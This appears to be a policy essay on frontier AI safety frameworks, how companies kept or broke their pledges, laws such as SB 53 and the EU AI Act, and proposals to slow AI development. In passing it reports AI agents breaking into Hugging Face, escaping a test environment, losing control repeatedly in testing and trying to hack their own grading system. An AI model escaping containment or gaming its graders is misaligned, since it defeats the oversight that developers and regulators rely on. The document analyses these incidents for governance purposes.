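At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that published one and six that didn't. The two companies missing from that list appear to be IBM and Samsung, which also signed. It is fair to say the eight companies broke their promise, since it had a deadline and they missed it.

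Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They compared the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised much more without inventing anything. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.)

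The benchmark is hard to meet because airlines and reactor operators have had decades to develop their rules. The criticism of the wording is more serious, because nobody can show that a company has taken too much risk if it never stated a limit. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

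### Ratings over time

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, publishes a broader rating. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | White House study, end of 2024 | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
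|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | 16% | D | F |

Most scores barely changed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored higher in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, but those ratings also counted research papers and model reports, so the change of method may partly explain their decline. Meta ranks slightly above Google DeepMind at SaferAI because its framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, where Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta.

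The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The racing models predict that this kind of retreat will spread between companies. But the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the pledges affected a grade. The evidence also ends two months before OpenAI halted some of its training, a step that might have raised the company's score.

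### What outsiders can check

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. In March 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later. The White House commitment to report on new models set no deadline, so Google arguably kept it, but people used the model for weeks before they could read about its risks.

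xAI's record is worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no such report, although its framework had promised to share test results, and published one some six weeks later. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Conduct that no document records is much harder to check. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Outsiders know about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips only because Jan Leike mentioned it when he resigned and other insiders later talked to a reporter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay outsiders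 to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and Anthropic and G42 have agreed to such reviews. The reviews would help most with promises that cost money, since companies seldom publish how they divide staff and computing power.

### How a law turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to write a safety framework and penalise them for not following it. Developers choose most of the framework's content. The European Union combines a similar duty with obligations that apply regardless of what a company has promised.

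| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same companies | Developers offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
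| What they must disclose | A framework and a report on each new frontier model to the public, and serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | A framework to the public, and serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | A framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the code |
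| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It also forbids misleading statements about those risks and protects employees who report them.

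Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' practices fell short of the code, with too little independent oversight and too few measurable thresholds.

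### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes less than eight minutes to bring in enough to pay the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation, and about 23 minutes for a $3 million fine in New York. The European Commission bases its 3% fine on the previous year's turnover, so the fine equals 11 days of that year's revenue, but fewer days of current revenue for a fast-growing company.

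The earlier illustrative estimate put the cost of delaying OpenAI's Astra by 27 days at about $300 million. A developer that compared this with a single $1 million fine would release the model. Fines could total much more if a court counted each day or each broken rule as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For now, the threat of publicity and of a lawsuit that exposes internal documents probably deters developers more than the fine does.

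### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

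OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

The evidence about the model was also disputed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of independent work.

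If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its promise. Even if OpenAI is right, it should have clarified the ambiguous rule before relying on its own reading to release a product. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have asked a court to decide, but his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no outcome has become public. His office was still developing its expertise in early 2026, when he told Reuters that it was building an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

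### An incident the new law missed

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone, because the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53 and was the first major developer to request changes to it.

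This request is some evidence that companies will accept stricter rules if their rivals have to follow them too. OpenAI was already tightening its monitoring, so a rule requiring everyone to do the same would have burdened it less than a competitor that had done nothing. But its proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

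California then sued OpenAI under older laws. The suit, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found.

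The suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), so it is partly a case about promises, though the court has not yet tested the allegations. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California courts have sometimes counted each misled consumer as a separate violation. If a product has millions of users, breaking this general consumer law could therefore cost its maker far more than breaking the law written for frontier AI.

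Other states are pressuring OpenAI. Florida sued it in June over ChatGPT, and a coalition of 15 states demanded more information about the break-in, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. A developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use could violate the ban on deceptive practices even if no AI law applies.

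On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

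The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order requiring changes, and can then seek large penalties if the company violates that order. The inquiry could still reveal a great deal, because the agency can demand internal records that the rating studies lack. Those records may stay confidential unless the case goes to court.

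### Whether the laws reward weak promises

A law that enforces a company's own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. The imaginary developer that promises four weeks of testing can be fined for stopping after three weeks, but a rival that promised only "appropriate" testing could stop after three days with little legal risk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

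The developer can also shorten the period in its rule to one week just before a launch. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a promise but lets it narrow the promise, as long as it publishes and justifies any important change within 30 days.

Anthropic's documents give this objection some support. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the law enforces the framework rather than the policy, California may never have been able to enforce the pause pledge, which Anthropic dropped two months later. But the law can't explain all the weakening, because OpenAI had added its competitor clause and xAI had removed its thresholds before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

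The law's supporters argued that fixed technical rules could soon be out of date. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The new one drew on the advice of an expert group the governor had convened, which recommended starting with transparency because the evidence on AI risks was changing so fast. The law also lists subjects that every framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of models inside the company, so a developer can't leave out a difficult subject, and customers, journalists and legislators can see if its answer is weak.

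This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but publicity has had limited effect so far. The July 2026 index found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The EU deals with the objection better, because a developer must reduce serious risks even if its framework promises little, and the Commission can challenge a framework it finds inadequate. New York's legislature tried something similar in 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Before the act took effect, the governor negotiated a version much closer to California's law.

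### What could override the state laws

Congress can replace state AI laws with a federal one, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so. Barmann reported in November that a comprehensive AI bill was still waiting for a vote despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the bill passes, its effect on SB 53 will depend on whether it expressly overrides state laws or conflicts with them.

In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. He can't repeal a state law by executive order, so a judge would have to agree that a particular law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law.

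The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. The FCC had already raised overriding state AI laws that September. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the FCC's inquiry, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The FCC can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. Congress wrote those powers for communications networks, so a rule about AI safety frameworks would probably face a strong legal challenge.

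A federal law could strengthen enforcement by setting higher fines or requiring outside audits. But if it cancelled the state laws without imposing a similar duty, a developer that ignored its own framework would again face few consequences in the US beyond general consumer law and the reaction of its customers and staff.

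## Proposals for all developers to slow down together

The state laws make developers follow rules they wrote themselves, so a careful company can still lose ground to a rival with weaker rules. A common limit is meant to solve this. In the earlier invented example, each company earned more by being careless, whatever its rival did, but both did better when both were careful than when both were careless. A rule that binds both gives them the better outcome. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI labs.

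Developers therefore argue that no one loses its position under a limit that applies to everyone. Whether that is true depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader finishes each model three months before its closest rival. If both must wait 75 days before using a new model for research, the lead stays at about three months. But if nobody may pass a certain level of ability before September, a leader that reached it in March and a rival that reached it in June both resume in September, and the lead is gone. In both cases, developers not bound by the rule gain on those that are.

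### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of AI developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison later put the total at 1,324 and named Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

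Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the main missing tool is a way to check that everyone else is keeping to an agreement. The letter did not commit the companies to anything, so it shows what many employees believed but is little evidence of what their employers would give up.

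### Amodei's waits, tests and evaluators

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

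His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work.

The November essay turned the plan into an outline for US legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five principles.

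| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company, with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |
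| Pacing | No training or release beyond set levels of ability without matching gains in safety |

The speed limit slows developers most when self-improvement is fastest. If a new model doubles the pace of research, a 90-day wait sets the developer back 45 days. The rule's weak point is the phrase "much stronger", since a developer could release a series of modest improvements and argue that none of them triggered the wait.

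During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. This is a real sacrifice, because these people are scarce and would otherwise have worked on the next product. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

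Anthropic's prospectus and safety policy similarly distinguish between acting alone and acting with others. Anthropic told investors that it intends to keep Claude's work on frontier models under human supervision, regardless of what its rivals do. Its most expensive safeguards remain recommendations for the whole industry.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. *Does intelligence need a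 hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reported that people at an October conference in Berkeley had already discussed limiting AI's ability.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The education technologist Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). His criticism is fair as the proposal stands, but the proposal would constrain developers if someone else set the threshold and judged their safeguards.

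Altman and Brockman suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that in a three-token text, it gave the tokens that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model would get the same perplexity by choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

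In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's internal scores, even though the scores show competitors where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores as logarithms. The last column converts them, assuming they are natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
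| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small differences in perplexity correspond to very large differences in what models can do, so a cap would need precise measurement. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models could give the same text a total probability of 1/64, but the one that split it into three tokens would have a perplexity of 4, and the one that split it into six would have a perplexity of 2. Developers could fix this by using the same test text and averaging over characters instead of tokens.

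Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised harder problems on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with others on the question, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Pachocki concedes part of the first point in his post, since letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity. A developer under a cap would want a bad score, and could get one by excluding the kind of writing used in the test from its training data. More reinforcement learning could also be bad for safety, because it trains models to earn high marks, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into the system that was grading them.

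In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for closed models, a year's progress would take almost two years under a cap. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Even so, a slowdown of that size would give Amodei much of the time he wants.

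Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on training compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer could improve its models this way without reaching a compute limit, but the improvement would show in its perplexity. Perplexity is probably worth reporting as one measure among several, but too weak to be the sole basis for stopping a training run.

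### Verification and competition law

A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating has the same reason to race as before. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly answers this objection by letting testers block training. Secrecy is another problem, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Evaluators who report to a regulator could solve it, since the regulator could read material withheld from the public.

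Large training runs are easier to observe than ideas, because they need tens of thousands of chips in one place. A strategy from the think tank RAND, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the US build ways to see how others use computing at home and abroad, and to verify possible agreements. But seeing how chips are used would not reveal a better algorithm running on the same chips.

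Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a private pact to slow down could count as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. There is good reason to be suspicious of a private pact, because if all developers postponed their next models, each could sell its existing one for longer before a better product forced the price down, and each would spend less on research. A statute would avoid the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a pact. It would also let elected officials, rather than the companies, decide how long to delay new models.

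### Developers abroad and open weights

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The year or two he hopes to gain would use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China or export controls that keep Chinese developers short of chips, and he supports both. The US and China have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a common limit.

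Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, worries more about theft. Speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argued that developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a rapidly improving system, and American companies could no longer risk stopping even if they saw their own models going wrong. On this view, security has to come early because it makes later restraint possible.

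Open-weight models reduce the margin further. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If closed models stopped improving for three months, the open ones might catch up, and nobody could recall their weights. But open models might also improve more slowly during a pause, because some developers train on the answers of stronger models (distillation) and would have less to copy. Willison reports that Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. How much these developers rely on distillation is unclear, so the three-month gap is a poor guide to how long a pause could last.

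### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic would benefit from some of what Amodei wants, particularly tighter chip controls on its Chinese rivals.

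Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The rules would not apply to small companies far from the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points.

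Critics who want more regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. He concluded that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Amodei's plan, which gives outsiders the power to block training, at least partly responds to that concern. The plan's details, above all who licenses and pays the testers, will matter more than his motives.

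### The case for a ban

Some people think a slower race would still end in disaster. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would probably kill everyone, because it would pursue goals its makers did not intend and be capable enough to achieve them. If this is right, a 90-day wait would help only if researchers used it to work out how to prevent this, and a threshold would help only if nobody could pass it by persuading a friendly evaluator.

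Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill along these lines in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which shows how hard it is to define a precursor without covering products already on sale. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

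Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. The objection about other countries also applies to his own plan, but less strongly, because a slower pace can be adjusted, unlike a ban. He disagrees with Bensinger and colleagues mainly about whether careful engineering can make the technology safe. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. This commits OpenAI to a ban only if it concludes that control is impossible.

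Neither approach is law. US legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The White House may still resist.

### What the proposals cost and who has adopted them

| Proposal | Cost to a leading developer | Effect on its lead | Who has adopted it |
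|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Little | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has promised similar access |
| Wait before research use | Slower research but no lost sales | Roughly preserved against rivals under the same rule | Anthropic, for 14 days |
| Outside power to block training | Possibly a whole product | The leader meets it first | No developer |
| Capability limits | Depends on where the limit is | Followers can catch up | No developer, though OpenAI and Anthropic have published scores |
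| Ban on superintelligence | All sales of more advanced systems | Followers can catch up | No developer |

Developers have so far adopted the cheapest measures. Anthropic's delay in training its next model and its pause in general releases cost more, but Anthropic chose their length and can end them. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It says this came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

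Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement, to $98.85, having fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. This suggests investors did not expect the announcement to be expensive for the company, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have doubted that Congress would act. They may also have noticed that a slowdown binding every rival could raise profits by saving research money and keeping current models on sale for longer. Supporting a joint limit is therefore weaker evidence of a company's willingness to make sacrifices than accepting a delay while its rivals carry on.
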